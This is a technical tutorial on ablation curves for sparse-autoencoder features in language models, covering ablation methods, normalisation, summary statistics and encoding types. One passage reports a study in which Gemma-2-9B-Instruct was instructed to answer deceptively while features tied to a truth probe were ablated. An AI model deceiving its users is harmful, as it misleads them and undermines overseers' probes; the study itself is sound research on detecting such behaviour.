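# Ablation curves and whether a concept is carried by few features or many

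## Features, ablation and the effect of a concept

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside trained neural networks, and they often ask how many internal parts carry a single concept. For example, a language model given a short biography of a woman will usually continue it with "she" rather than "he", so the numbers it computes to choose that word must depend on the subject's gender. Removing the five internal features most closely linked to "female" might be enough to eliminate the preference for "she", or it might take removing five hundred.

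Whether a concept is carried by few features or many matters in practice. A person can look through five features in an afternoon, check what else they do and switch them off. Few people will check each of five hundred, and switching off that many is more likely to damage something unrelated. Researchers often study this with an ablation curve, which plots how much of the concept's effect disappears as they remove more features. The meaning of the curve depends on what a feature is, what removing it does to the network, and what the researcher measures afterwards.

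### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, a list of numbers that later layers take as input. The list has several hundred numbers in a small model and several thousand in a large one. Many of the experiments below work on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

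A neuron is one position in such a list. Some authors reserve the word for units inside a layer's feed-forward block, but *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses it for any single coordinate. A direction is a fixed set of weights, one for each coordinate, and the amount of an activation that lies along it is the weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. According to the linear representation hypothesis, which *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) takes as its starting point, models represent concepts as directions. A model has many more concepts to represent than it has neurons, but it can fit them in by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

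A toy example shows why superposition makes single neurons hard to interpret. Suppose an activation has only two neurons and the model has to represent three concepts, "female", "plural" and "French". It can place them at equal angles in the plane, with "female" at (1, 0), "plural" at (−0.5, 0.87) and "French" at (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron changes with all three concepts and the second with two. Setting the first neuron to zero removes "female" but also distorts the other two. The arrangement still works as long as few of the concepts occur together, and with hundreds of dimensions the overlaps can be far smaller than in this example.

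Removing a neuron is seldom the same as removing a concept. When Marks and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate the interpretability of units in Pythia-70M (a small open language model), the raters found neurons significantly harder to interpret than the features of a sparse autoencoder. For choosing the right verb form after a singular or plural subject, fewer than 100 units of the autoencoder-based description accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. This comparison somewhat favors the autoencoder, because some of its units were whole error terms, each with as many dimensions as the activation itself. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that comparing these with single neurons is unfair. Some researchers still study circuits in terms of neurons, as in the more recent paper *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*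 (2026).

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train on a model's activations in order to recover the directions that superposition has packed together. It works in two steps. The encoder takes an activation h and computes a long list of feature strengths f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, nearly all of them zero for any given token:

f = ReLU(W h + c)

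Here W and c are learned weights and offsets, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation. Each feature i has its own direction dᵢ, and the decoder adds up these directions in proportion to the feature strengths, plus a constant vector b. The rebuilt activation is never quite right, and the remainder is the reconstruction error ε. Together this gives

h = Σ fᵢ dᵢ + b + ε

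One term of the training objective penalises the squared size of ε, which favours accurate reconstruction. In the basic design, a second term penalises the sum of the feature strengths, which favours using few features per token. The dictionary contains many more features than an activation has numbers. Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many, which gives 32,768 features for Pythia-70M, whose activations have 512 numbers. The training objective does not specify which concepts the features should represent. A researcher labels a feature afterwards, for example as "female", by looking at the texts on which it is active and at the words whose probability changes when it is removed.

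The size of the error varies. Marks and colleagues report that it accounts for 1 to 15% of the variance of the activations. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured a substantial normalised squared error of 0.21 in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a larger model from Google. SAE features have other faults that directly affect the ablation curve, such as staying inactive on some inputs where their label suggests they should be active. Only the error term, however, matters for the definition of ablation.

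### Removing a feature

To ablate a set S of features, the researcher runs the model up to the chosen layer, passes the activation through the encoder to get the strengths fᵢ, and subtracts what the features in S contribute:

h′ = h − Σ fᵢ dᵢ, summed over the features in S

The model then continues its computation from h′. For example, if a "female" feature has strength 4 on the token "nurse", the researcher subtracts four times the feature's direction from the activation at that token. At tokens where the feature is inactive, its strength is zero, so the subtraction changes nothing.

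Many implementations instead compute h′ by setting the chosen strengths to zero, letting the decoder rebuild the activation from the rest, and adding ε back. Substituting the formula for h shows that the result is identical. Without the last step, the model would continue from an activation that lacks the whole reconstruction error as well as the chosen features, so its output could shift even if S were empty. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) restore the error in most of their interventions in *SAEBench*, a set of standard tests for SAEs, to confine the change to the features they target. They leave it out in one test, where they transplant the features of one city into another to change the country that the model names, because restoring the error there often lowered the score by about 0.02, a drop they do not explain.

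Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, instead solve this problem by leaving the error out of both runs and comparing the rebuilt activation with and without the feature. The two runs again differ by exactly fᵢ dᵢ at the layer in question. But both use a model whose activations are already somewhat inaccurate, and because the later layers are not linear, the same subtraction can have a different effect there than in the intact model. Restoring the error is therefore safer for a claim about how the model normally works, but any part of the concept that the SAE failed to capture is in ε and remains there however many features the researcher removes.

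Removal also needs a reference value, since a feature must have some strength after the intervention.

- Zero ablation sets the feature's strength to 0.
- Mean ablation sets it to the feature's average over a reference dataset.
- Resample ablation, or patching, sets it to the value the feature takes on a different input, for instance on "The teachers" when the original text is "The teacher".

For neurons, the choice between zero and mean ablation matters because a neuron's usual value may be far from zero, and setting it to zero can push the model into a state that no real text produces. Shan and Mueller (2025) argue in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* that SAE features avoid this problem, and that zeroing features in a well-trained SAE is equivalent to mean ablation of the activation. The argument is convincing for features that are inactive on most text, since their usual value is zero,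 but weaker for features that are active on a large share of tokens.

### What to measure afterwards

After ablating features, researchers need to measure how much of the concept was removed, and the most direct way is to look at the model's output. Shan and Mueller had an instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B label lists of eight first names as male or female, then repeated the test after zeroing features. Before ablation, the model labeled 87.3% of the names correctly. For occupations, which have no correct answer, they measured how far the model's labels departed from an even split between men and women. These measures correspond to what a user would notice, but they are coarse, because an ablation can remove most of the model's preference for an answer without changing the answer it gives.

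A logit difference picks up such partial losses. Logits are the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next token before it turns them into probabilities, and for the gender case the natural measure is

m = logit("she") − logit("he")

If m is 3 before the ablation and 1 afterwards, the ablation has removed two thirds of the preference, although the model still writes "she". Some papers use the difference of log-probabilities instead, as Marks and colleagues do with "is" and "are". For two tokens in the same position the two definitions agree, because turning logits into log-probabilities subtracts the same constant from each. With more than two candidates, one can subtract the mean logit of the wrong answers from the logit of the right one. Chanin and colleagues do this in a spelling task, comparing the correct first letter with the other 25.

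Because of the subtraction, m stays the same when "she" and "he" fall by the same amount. *GKnow* (2026) reports that ablating the five highest-ranked neurons in the language model Olmo, on prompts where stereotypes guide the choice of pronoun, lowered the probability of personal pronouns in general. A researcher who tracked only the probability of "she" might conclude that the model no longer represented gender, when it had become less likely to produce any personal pronoun.

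The last common measure is the accuracy of a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations to predict, say, whether a text is about a woman. Probes take little compute. Karvonen and colleagues calculate two of their ablation scores from stored activations alone, without running the rest of the model. Because such a measurement doesn't involve the later layers, it cannot show what those layers use. A probe shows that information is present in the activation in a form that the probe can read. If its accuracy drops after an ablation, the probe relied on the ablated features, but a new probe trained on the altered activations might still find the concept elsewhere.

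Tiwari and colleagues checked how far the two kinds of evidence can diverge. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual questions deceptively with "True" or "False", took an existing truth probe, and ablated features in sets of 16. For each set, they recorded how often the model's answer flipped and how far the probe's reading moved relative to its starting value.

| Features removed (16 in each case) | Answers that flipped | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
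|---|---|---|
| Directions closest to the probe's | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| High on both the probe's ranking and the model's | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Largest contribution to the probe, counting feature strength | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Ablating the features closest to the probe changed the probe's reading three times as much as ablating the shared set did, but flipped half as many answers. A larger effect on the probe does not always come with fewer flipped answers, since the set in the third row had the largest effect on both measures. These results come from one model, one layer and one SAE, but they are enough to rule out using the change in a probe's reading as a stand-in for the change in the model's answers.

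The distinction matters for the best-known experiment with gender. Marks and colleagues trained a linear classifier on activations of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. On a balanced set of biographies, the classifier's answers matched gender 87.4% of the time and profession only 61.9%. They then found 67 features that influenced the classifier and zeroed the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. The match with gender fell to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected by chance, and the match with profession rose to 88.5%. Removing 55 neurons instead left the match with gender at 73.2%, even though the neurons were chosen using gender labels, which the first method did not need. For this classifier, the answer to the opening question lies between five and five hundred. The experiment does not show whether Pythia-70M itself would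 still prefer "she" in a biography of a woman after losing the same 55 features.

### Whether a feature is needed and whether it is enough

Ablation tests whether features are needed for an effect, while steering tests whether they are enough to produce it. In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of dᵢ to the activation, or fixes fᵢ at a high value, and checks whether the model now writes "she" in a biography of a man.

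Steering and ablation can give very different counts of the features that carry a concept. Karvonen and colleagues note that steering a few important features can change a model's behaviour even when the concept is spread over many, whereas zeroing features removes the concept's influence completely only if the researcher has found every feature that carries it. This is because steering can raise one feature to many times its usual strength, enough to outweigh a hundred others, but ablation can remove only what the feature was contributing. Some methods called removal are closer to steering. The *SAEBench* test of erasing biology knowledge, for example, sets features to negative values whenever they become active, which removes their contribution and also pushes the model away from the concept.

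Erasing a concept can also take many more features than reading it. *AudioSAE* (2026) reports that, in an audio model, about 10 to 150 of 6,144 features were enough for a classifier on two-class tasks such as identifying the speaker's gender, but removing all task information required suppressing about 2,000. The number of features that are enough to read a concept can therefore be much smaller than the number that carry it. These are probe results, so they describe what the activations contain, not what the model does with it.

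A feature can also be necessary for the right answer but useless for steering. Hoang and colleagues removed the same feature in many different contexts in Gemma-2-2B and compared the resulting changes in the logits. These changes rarely lined up along a single direction. For features involved in copying or rule-following, they mostly scattered, as one would expect if such a feature helps to output whatever word the context requires. A weak effect from ablating one feature does not prove that it plays no part, because other features may carry the same information on the same input. To test for this, researchers have to remove the features together.

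## How an ablation curve is built and read

Removing features one at a time can hide most of their combined effect. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) found this in small image classifiers in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*. Removing a single neuron often barely reduced accuracy, but removing several together often reduced it by more than the sum of their separate effects. They therefore ranked the neurons by a score computed on one set of images, zeroed increasing numbers of them, and plotted the classification error on another set. An ablation curve for the features of a sparse autoencoder is built the same way.

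### The procedure

1. Choose an output measure m, such as logit("she") − logit("he"), and record its value m(0) in the intact model. Estimate the floor, which is the value m would take if the concept were wholly absent.
2. On one set of inputs, score every feature for its link to the concept and sort the features by that score.
3. On a separate set of inputs, ablate the top k features together and record m(k).
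4. Repeat step 3 for k = 1, 5, 10, 50 and so on, starting each time from the intact model.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with random features that are active about as often and about as strongly as the top-ranked ones.

The choice of score in step 2 can change the whole curve, but the other steps are the same for any score. Step 3 uses separate inputs because an SAE has tens of thousands of features, and some of them will score highly by chance on any particular set of prompts. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) selected features on 7,063 prompts and measured interventions on 1,755 others, after dropping ten prompts that appeared in both sets.

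The random features in step 5 show how much loss would result from removing any k features of the same kind. Hoang and colleagues ran this control in Gemma-2-2B on a copying task, in which the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a word pattern and output the word that followed it. They ablated five features of a TopK SAE, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features on each token, and accuracy fell from 100% to 65.1%. When they ablated 20 other sets of five features with similar frequency and strength, accuracy averaged 95.7%. With a basic ReLU SAE, ablating the five selected features lowered accuracy only to 95.7%, and ablating the random sets lowered it to 98.3%. Ablating similar features at random would therefore have caused about two fifths of the small loss seen with the selected features.

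Without the matching, the control is nearly worthless. Suppose an SAE has 16,384 features, of which 100 are active on each token. If a researcher draws 50 features uniformly at random, on average only 0.3 of them are active on a given token, so ablating them changes nothing on most tokens. But the top-ranked features are usually active on the tokens that matter. They may also have similar directions, in which case removing them shifts the activation further than removing even a matched random set. To allow for this, Guo and colleagues repeated their comparisons of feature sets after dividing each effect by the size of the change to the activation.

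### From a raw loss to a share

A loss of 20 points of accuracy can be most of a concept's effect or a small part of it. To compare curves, one divides the loss by the largest loss that removing the concept could cause:

R(k) = (m(0) − m(k)) / (m(0) − floor)

R(k) is 0 when the measure has not fallen and 1 when it has reached its floor. In the professor-and-nurse experiment of Marks and colleagues, removing 55 features lowered the match with gender from 87.4% to 54.0%. If the floor is chance, 50%, then R(55) = 33.4 / 37.4, or 89%. A floor of zero would give 38%, which would suggest that most of the gender information was still in use.

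The floor for a logit difference may differ from zero. Without any information about the subject's gender, a model might still give "he" a higher logit because that word is more common in its training text. If m were −0.5 in that case, a fall from 3 to 1 would be 57% of the effect, rather than the 67% calculated with a floor of zero. A researcher can estimate the floor by measuring m on biographies with every sign of gender edited out.

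R(k) can fall at some steps, because some features make the answer less likely. When Guo and colleagues gave Gemma-2-9B the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", zeroing one feature raised the probability of "Turkish" from 0.349 to 0.403. If such a feature is among the top k, removing it lowers R(k), possibly below zero. Removing many features that make the answer more likely can also lower m below its floor, so that R(k) exceeds 1.

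### Summary numbers and three idealised curves

Several numbers can summarise the shape of a curve.

- The slope between two values of k is (R(k₂) − R(k₁)) / (k₂ − k₁), the average share of the effect that each additional feature removes.
- k50 and k90 are the smallest numbers of top-ranked features whose joint removal eliminates 50% and 90% of the effect.
- The area under the curve is the average height of R(k) between k = 0 and the largest k tested. It is large when most of the loss comes early.
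- The effective number of features is (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ², where wᵢ is the share of the effect that feature i carries. If n features have equal shares, it equals n, and if one feature carries everything, it equals 1.

The table gives these numbers for three invented cases in which 100 features carry the whole effect and their contributions add up. In one, a single feature accounts for 80% of the effect and the other 99 split the rest equally. In another, each feature's share is proportional to 1/rank, so the second-ranked feature has half the share of the top one and the tenth-ranked has a tenth. In the third, all the shares are equal.

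| | One feature holds 80% | Shares proportional to 1/rank | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| Top 5 | 81% | 44% | 5% |
| Top 10 | 82% | 56% | 10% |
| Top 50 | 90% | 87% | 50% |
| k50 | 1 | 8 | 50 |
| k90 | 51 | 60 | 90 |
| Area | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Effective number | 1.6 | 16 | 100 |

In the case with one dominant feature, the encoding is clearly concentrated and the effective number is close to 1. Yet removing 90% of the effect takes 51 features, almost as many as when the shares fall as 1/rank. The effective number squares the shares, so a long tail of small ones barely affects it. For understanding what drives the concept, k50 is therefore more informative than k90, but erasing the concept requires k90 or an even stricter target.

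The 1/rank curve is harder to classify. Ten features carry more than half of the effect, which suggests concentration, but the last tenth is spread over 40 features. The curve's appearance also depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. With k on a linear scale, the curve rises steeply and then flattens. On a logarithmic scale, which is roughly what spacing k = 1, 5, 10 and 50 evenly produces, it is nearly a straight line and the loss looks steady.

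The area also depends on where the researcher stops. If the ranking included another 100 features unrelated to the concept, the area for equal shares would rise from 0.50 to 0.75, even though the model would carry the concept in the same way. Areas are comparable only between curves that run to the same k. The effective number is limited in a different way, because it requires a positive share for each feature and shares that add up to the whole, which real features may not have. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) describes the underlying assumption, that a linear combination of features approximates the model's output, as common in attribution research.

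### Deletion curves in image attribution

Researchers have long drawn similar curves for image classifiers, using input pixels instead of internal features. An attribution map scores each pixel by its importance to the prediction. To draw a deletion curve, researchers replace the pixels in order, starting with the highest score, and track the prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, gives the usual reading that if the map is faithful to the model, the prediction falls faster than it does when pixels are replaced in random order. To draw an insertion curve, researchers start with a blank or neutral input and add pixels to it.

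Researchers use deletion curves to evaluate attribution maps, and ablation curves to try to describe the network. Both curves depend on the ranking as well as the network, so a slow decline can mean either that the effect is spread across many features or that the ranking put the wrong features first.

The image literature also shows why a single summary number can mislead. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) compares a new masking method with occlusion, an older method that scores parts of an image by covering them. The occlusion curve is steeper at first, but the new method overtakes it after about 20% of the pixels are removed and scores better on total area. Which method looks better therefore depends on whether a researcher compares initial slopes or total areas. These measures can also disagree about two concepts in a language model if one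 depends heavily on a few features but also has a long tail of weaker ones.

*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) uses the area between the deletion curve and a straight line joining its endpoints. For the three idealised cases above, this gives about 0.40, 0.31 and 0, the last being the correct score for the equal-share case. However, because the line ends at the last measured point, a curve that stops far short of the floor can bend sharply even though most of the effect remains. If scores rise during deletion, an intermediate score may exceed the starting score, and a normalised area can then fall outside the range from 0 to 1, as described in *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (2024).

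### A worked example with induction features

In 2026 an independent researcher posted a small experiment that shows how much the choice of denominator matters. It concerns induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern, such as predicting B after "A B … A". The researcher trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the activations after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, gave the model 2,000 such sequences, and ranked features by how much more active they were on these sequences than on matched controls. With the SAE in place and nothing ablated, the model predicted B about 58% of the time.

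| Features removed | Points of accuracy lost | Points lost per extra feature | Share of the top-50 loss | Share of the 58% baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.6 | 0.52 | 26% | 4% |
| 10 | 4.7 | 0.42 | 47% | 8% |
| 25 | 8.9 | 0.28 | 88% | 15% |
| 50 | 10.1 | 0.05 | 100% | 17% |

The effect looks fairly concentrated when measured as a share of the accuracy lost by removing all 50 features. Removing about 11 features causes half of that loss, removing the top 25 causes 88% of it, and the area under the curve is 0.72. But removing all 50 still leaves 83% of the model's baseline accuracy, and no tested value of k removes close to half of it. Measured against the baseline, the area under the curve is 0.13.

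The second denominator is the one in the definition of R(k), with a floor of zero, which is reasonable because a model that ignored the repetition would seldom guess B. Dividing by the top-50 loss assumes that these 50 features carry all of the model's induction ability. The flattening of the curve between 25 and 50 doesn't establish this, because it shows only that the features ranked from 26 to 50 add little. The rest of the ability may lie in features further down the ranking, in the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, or in other layers. At the slope of the last interval, it would take roughly another thousand features to bring the accuracy to zero.

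The effective number has the same limitation, because it describes how 50 features share 17% of the accuracy and leaves out the other 83%. It would be about 29 if the features within each interval of the table contributed equally, and smaller if they contributed unequally.

One person ran this experiment on one layer, in their spare time and on a consumer graphics card, and warns against relying on the effect sizes. Retraining the SAE from two other random starting points changed the top-50 loss from 10.1 points to 18.8 and 12.2. If the baseline stayed near 58%, the new losses are 32% and 21% of the accuracy. The measurement is therefore uncertain by almost a factor of two, although the top 50 features account for less than half of the ability in all three SAEs. The researcher also ablated 50 random features, which lowered accuracy by less than one point, but did not describe matching them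 to the top 50. With 100 features active per token, ablating 50 random features leaves most tokens unchanged, as calculated earlier.

The copying result of Hoang and colleagues comes from the same model and layer but suggests that copying depends on a few features. Ablating their five TopK features caused a 35-point drop, compared with 2.6 points for the top five in the induction test. Their SAE had four times as many features. They selected features that were active on at least 90% of the prompts instead of ranking them by the contrast with controls, and they kept only prompts that the intact model answered correctly. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap. Without an experiment that varies them one at a time, it is premature to conclude either that copying in Gemma-2-2B depends on a few features or that it is spread across many.

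### Damage that is not removal

R(k) measures the share of a concept removed only if the ablation removes the concept and does nothing else. This assumption is doubtful even for images, since deletion tests may introduce errors because the classifier was never trained to interpret missing or replaced pixels, according to *EvalAttAI* (2023). Similarly, an ablated activation can be one that no text would produce, and the later layers may respond to it in ways that have little to do with the concept.

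Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the damage into two parts. Deletion is the loss of information that the component was carrying about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value, which may make the model treat the input as if it were a different one, or contradict what the rest of the activation indicates. Only deletion measures the importance of the component. To reduce spoofing, they replace the component's value with the constant a that does the least harm:

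a* = the value of a that minimises the average loss between the ablated model's predictions and the intact model's

A constant cannot carry information about a particular input, so replacing an activation with any constant removes the same information. If replacing it with zero causes more loss than replacing it with a*, the extra loss must come from spoofing.

They compared the methods on GPT-2-small, using sentences in which two people go to a store, one gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. For the median attention head or feed-forward block, the loss from optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation, 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation and 17.7% of the loss from resample ablation. Zeroing a typical component therefore made it look about nine times as important as replacing it with the best constant did. Zeroing an SAE feature should usually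 cause less spoofing than zeroing a whole component, but the GPT-2-small results do not show how much less.

A full curve takes a lot of computation with optimal ablation, because the best constants for 50 features removed together may differ from the best constant for each removed alone. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate the parts of a model responsible for a task, computes one constant per component in advance. It starts from the component's mean, adjusts the constant for up to 1,000 training steps, and reuses it wherever that component is ablated. This takes much less computation, but the constants are no longer guaranteed to do the least possible harm when components are ablated together.

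#### Zero and mean ablation

In the induction experiment, zero and mean ablation gave opposite results for one attention head. The researcher wanted to know which head was driving the highest-ranked induction feature. Setting the output of head 3 to zero cut the feature's activity by 57%, and the researcher had begun writing up head 3 as the source. Replacing the head's output with its mean raised the activity by 7%. Under mean ablation, no head in the layer changed the feature's activity by more than about 14%.

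The researcher thinks the 57% was an artefact because no attention head's output was ever exactly zero during training. That is plausible, but the researcher took the mean over the same induction sequences, so anything that head 3 writes on all of them is part of the mean and survives the ablation. If head 3 drives the feature about equally on each sequence, mean ablation will barely change the feature's activity. The two results therefore don't settle the role of head 3. Taking the mean over text without repeated patterns would be a better test. Zero and mean ablation did agree on a different feature, which lost about 30% of its activity under both when the researcher ablated head 6.

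The same problem exists for any concept. If a researcher replaces a "female" feature with its mean over biographies of women, the feature stays on and the ablation curve stays flat. Optimal ablation is at least as vulnerable, because the constant that hurts performance least on biographies of women is one that signals a female subject. So the reference inputs have to include cases with and without the concept.

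Mean ablation adds sparse features to tokens where they were absent. If a feature has strength 4 on one token in twenty and zero elsewhere, its mean is 0.2, so mean ablation lowers it on that one token and raises it to 0.2 on the other nineteen. Ablating 50 such features this way leaves 50 small signals in every token. Zero ablation avoids this, which is a good reason to prefer it for features that are seldom active. For neurons, the difference between the methods is sometimes small. Amjad and colleagues mostly set neurons to zero, and in a few of their networks, replacing them with the mean did slightly less damage.

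#### Incoherent output at large k

Damage also grows with the number of features removed. Shan and Mueller ablated up to 100 features per layer in Gemma-2-9B and then checked whether the model could still produce a clean list of labels. They measured the output's perplexity under another language model, GPT-2 Large, which is higher when the text is less predictable to that model. Ablating the features that most affected the output, according to a gradient-based estimate, raised perplexity by 30% on average, while ablating the features whose activity correlated best with the demographic groups raised it by 4%. Many researchers would rank the first, more damaging set of features at the top of an ablation curve.

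Most of the labels were still valid (92.5% for the features with the largest estimated influence), but the rest are a problem for any accuracy curve. Counting an unusable answer as wrong raises R(k) even though the model may still have the concept, while discarding it limits m(k) to the inputs on which the model still gives a usable answer. At a large enough k, the model fails at every task and R(k) approaches 1 for every concept.

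Matched random features help to find the point where this begins. If removing 10 random features leaves the effect unchanged and removing 500 reduces it by a third, the right-hand part of the curve describes a damaged model as much as a missing concept. Subtracting the random curve from the concept's curve assumes that the two kinds of damage are additive, so it is safer to plot both and report a second measure unrelated to the concept, such as the model's loss on ordinary text. These checks catch only errors that make the effect look easier to remove than it is. Self-repair, in which later parts of the network compensate for an ablation, makes the effect look harder to remove.

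### Why summed attribution scores are not an ablation curve

Some plots look like ablation curves although nobody removed any features to make them. They start from attribution scores, which estimate the effect of an ablation from the gradient of the output measure:

aᵢ = fᵢ × (dᵢ · ∇m)

Here ∇m is the direction in which a small change of the activation raises m fastest, and aᵢ approximates how much m would fall if feature i alone were set to zero. One backward pass through the network gives the scores of all the features, which takes far less compute than thousands of separate ablations. The researcher sorts the features by the absolute size of aᵢ, largest first, and plots the running sum of these sizes as a share of the total. Shan and Mueller draw such a curve for demographic predictions, using a refined estimate that averages the gradient over several steps between zero and the feature's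 actual strength.

The approximation is often good enough to rank single features. Guo and colleagues found that, across four models, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect for 91 to 97% of the single-feature ablations that had any effect. But adding up the scores gives wrong results even if the model is perfectly linear. Suppose three features contribute +4, −3 and +2 to m, so that m = 3, and the floor is zero.

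| Features removed | Summed attribution | Ablation curve R(k) |
|---|---|---|
| +4 | 44% | 133% |
| +4 and −3 | 78% | 33% |
| All three | 100% | 100% |

Removing the largest feature takes m from 3 to −1, so the model now scores the opposite answer higher. The attribution curve shows the largest feature as 44% of the total, because it counts the feature that works against the answer as if it supported the answer.

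In a nonlinear model, features also interact. If either of two features is enough to produce "she" and both are active, a small change to one of them may have no effect on m. Both then get an attribution of zero, although removing the pair eliminates the preference. Guo and colleagues compared the gradient's prediction with the measured effect of ablating a whole set of features, and checked how much of the gap interactions explain. Interactions accounted for more than half of the gap in Gemma-2-9B, but not in the other three models.

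The shape of an attribution curve also depends partly on how it is drawn. The scores are in descending order, so each step is at most as large as the one before, and the curve can never start slowly and then steepen. It always ends at 100% because the denominator is the sum of the scores, even if the features together carry only a small part of the concept's effect, like the 50 induction features in Gemma-2-2B. A researcher who already has the scores can measure m(k) directly by keeping their order and running the model with the top k features removed.

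## Concentrated, distributed and redundant encoding

An ablation curve shows how a model's output changes as researchers remove features. They usually want to use it to learn how the intact model encodes a concept, but quite different encodings can produce the same curve. Definitions that refer to a single input and specific sets of features make these encodings easier to tell apart.

### What the three terms mean

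For a given input, L(S) is the share of the concept's effect that disappears when a researcher ablates a set S of features together. L(S) is 0 if the ablation changes nothing and 1 if it removes the whole effect.

- The encoding is concentrated if a small set S carries nearly everything. Ablating S removes almost the whole effect, and ablating all the other features removes almost none of it.
- The encoding is distributed if many features each carry a small share and the shares add up, so that L(S) is roughly the sum of the losses from ablating the features in S one at a time.
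- The encoding is redundant if two or more separate sets can each carry the effect alone. Ablating one of the sets changes little, but ablating all of them removes everything.

The definition of concentrated encoding needs both of its conditions. Suppose an effect depends on every one of a hundred features. Ablating any single feature would then remove the whole effect, even though no single feature could produce it. A redundant encoding can also involve many features, as when the model holds two copies of the information and each copy is shared among 50 features. This encoding is not distributed in the sense defined here, because the losses are not additive. Ablating any one feature has no effect while the other copy is intact. There is no agreed limit on how many features count as few.

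"Distributed" also has an older meaning, which Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart used in a 1986 chapter on distributed representations. In a distributed scheme, each concept is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many concepts. The opposite is a local scheme, with one unit per concept. By this definition, even a single SAE feature in Pythia-70M is distributed, because its direction has weights on 512 neurons that also contribute to other features. A concept can therefore be distributed over neurons but concentrated in SAE features, so a claim about its encoding is incomplete without specifying the units.

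### Inferring function from damage

The practice of inferring an encoding from an ablation curve comes from neuroscience. In the 1920s, the psychologist Karl Lashley trained rats to run mazes, removed different amounts of their cortex, and found that their performance depended far more on the amount removed than on its location. He called this mass action and concluded that the memory of a maze had no specific location. Walter Hunter objected in 1930 that rats use several senses to find their way. A larger lesion damages more of these senses, so performance can fall as lesions get larger even if each sense has its own place in the cortex. The same objection applies to an ablation curve averaged over many inputs.

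Later researchers called a slow decline in performance under increasing damage "graceful degradation", and took it as typical of distributed representations. But the decline also depends on what the network has learned. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) describes experiments in which researchers deleted more and more neurons from image classifiers. Networks that had learned to generalise withstood the deletions much better than networks that had memorised their training images.

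Another objection applies even to a perfectly precise lesion. The psychologist Richard Gregory pointed out in 1961 that removing a resistor from a radio may make it howl, but this doesn't mean the resistor is a howl suppressor. The howl shows how the remaining parts behave without it. Similarly, an ablated model's output depends on what its remaining features and later layers do, as well as on what the missing feature contributed.

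### Four premises

To infer an encoding from an ablation curve, a researcher has to assume four things:

1. Removal is clean. The ablation takes away what the features contribute and does no other damage.
2. Effects add. Removing a feature costs the same whatever else is missing, and nothing compensates for the loss.
3. The ranking is right. The features that matter most come first.
4. The dictionary's features are the model's own units.

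If all four hold on every input, R(k) is the sum of the top k features' shares, and each step of the curve is one feature's share. Damage from the ablation itself, described above, can make a concept look more concentrated than it is. A poor ranking puts important features late, and an SAE that splits one unit of the model into several makes a concentrated concept look distributed. Failures of additivity can make a concept look more or less concentrated, depending on how additivity fails.

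### Different encodings with similar curves

The table gives R(k) for six invented encodings, with a perfect ranking and no damage from the ablation.

| Encoding | Top 1 | Top 2 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten features with equal shares on every input | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| Ten kinds of input, each relying on one feature of its own | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| Two full copies of five features each, ranked alternately | 0% | 20% | 40% | 100% |
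| The same two copies, ranked one after the other | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Three features, all needed together | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One feature that carries everything | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The encodings in the first two rows are very different, but their pooled curves are identical. When the features have equal shares, each one matters a little on every input. When each kind of input has its own feature, a single feature carries the concept on any given input, and the pooled curve is gradual only because it averages over the kinds of input. Plotting a separate curve for each kind distinguishes the two encodings, because the curves rise by 10% at every step with equal shares and jump from 0 to 100% with one feature per kind.

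In the rows with two copies, the model uses whichever copy is more complete. If the ranking alternates between the copies, both lose features at the same rate, and the curve stays within 10 points of the equal-share curve. If all of one copy comes first, the curve stays at zero for the first five features, and a researcher who stopped there would conclude that those features had nothing to do with the concept. Ablating each feature alone distinguishes redundancy from equal shares, because each removal has no effect in the redundant case and a 10% effect in the equal-share case.

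The last two rows differ only in what a feature can do without the others. A researcher can distinguish them by removing every feature except the top one and checking whether the effect survives.

#### Flat accuracy

Accuracy curves can also mislead, because accuracy depends only on whether the logit difference m is above zero. Suppose m = 3 and ten features contribute 0.3 each. After nine removals, m is 0.3 and the answer is still correct, although 90% of the effect has gone. The logit difference would fall steadily, while accuracy would stay flat and then drop all at once, much like the curve for the two copies ranked one after the other.

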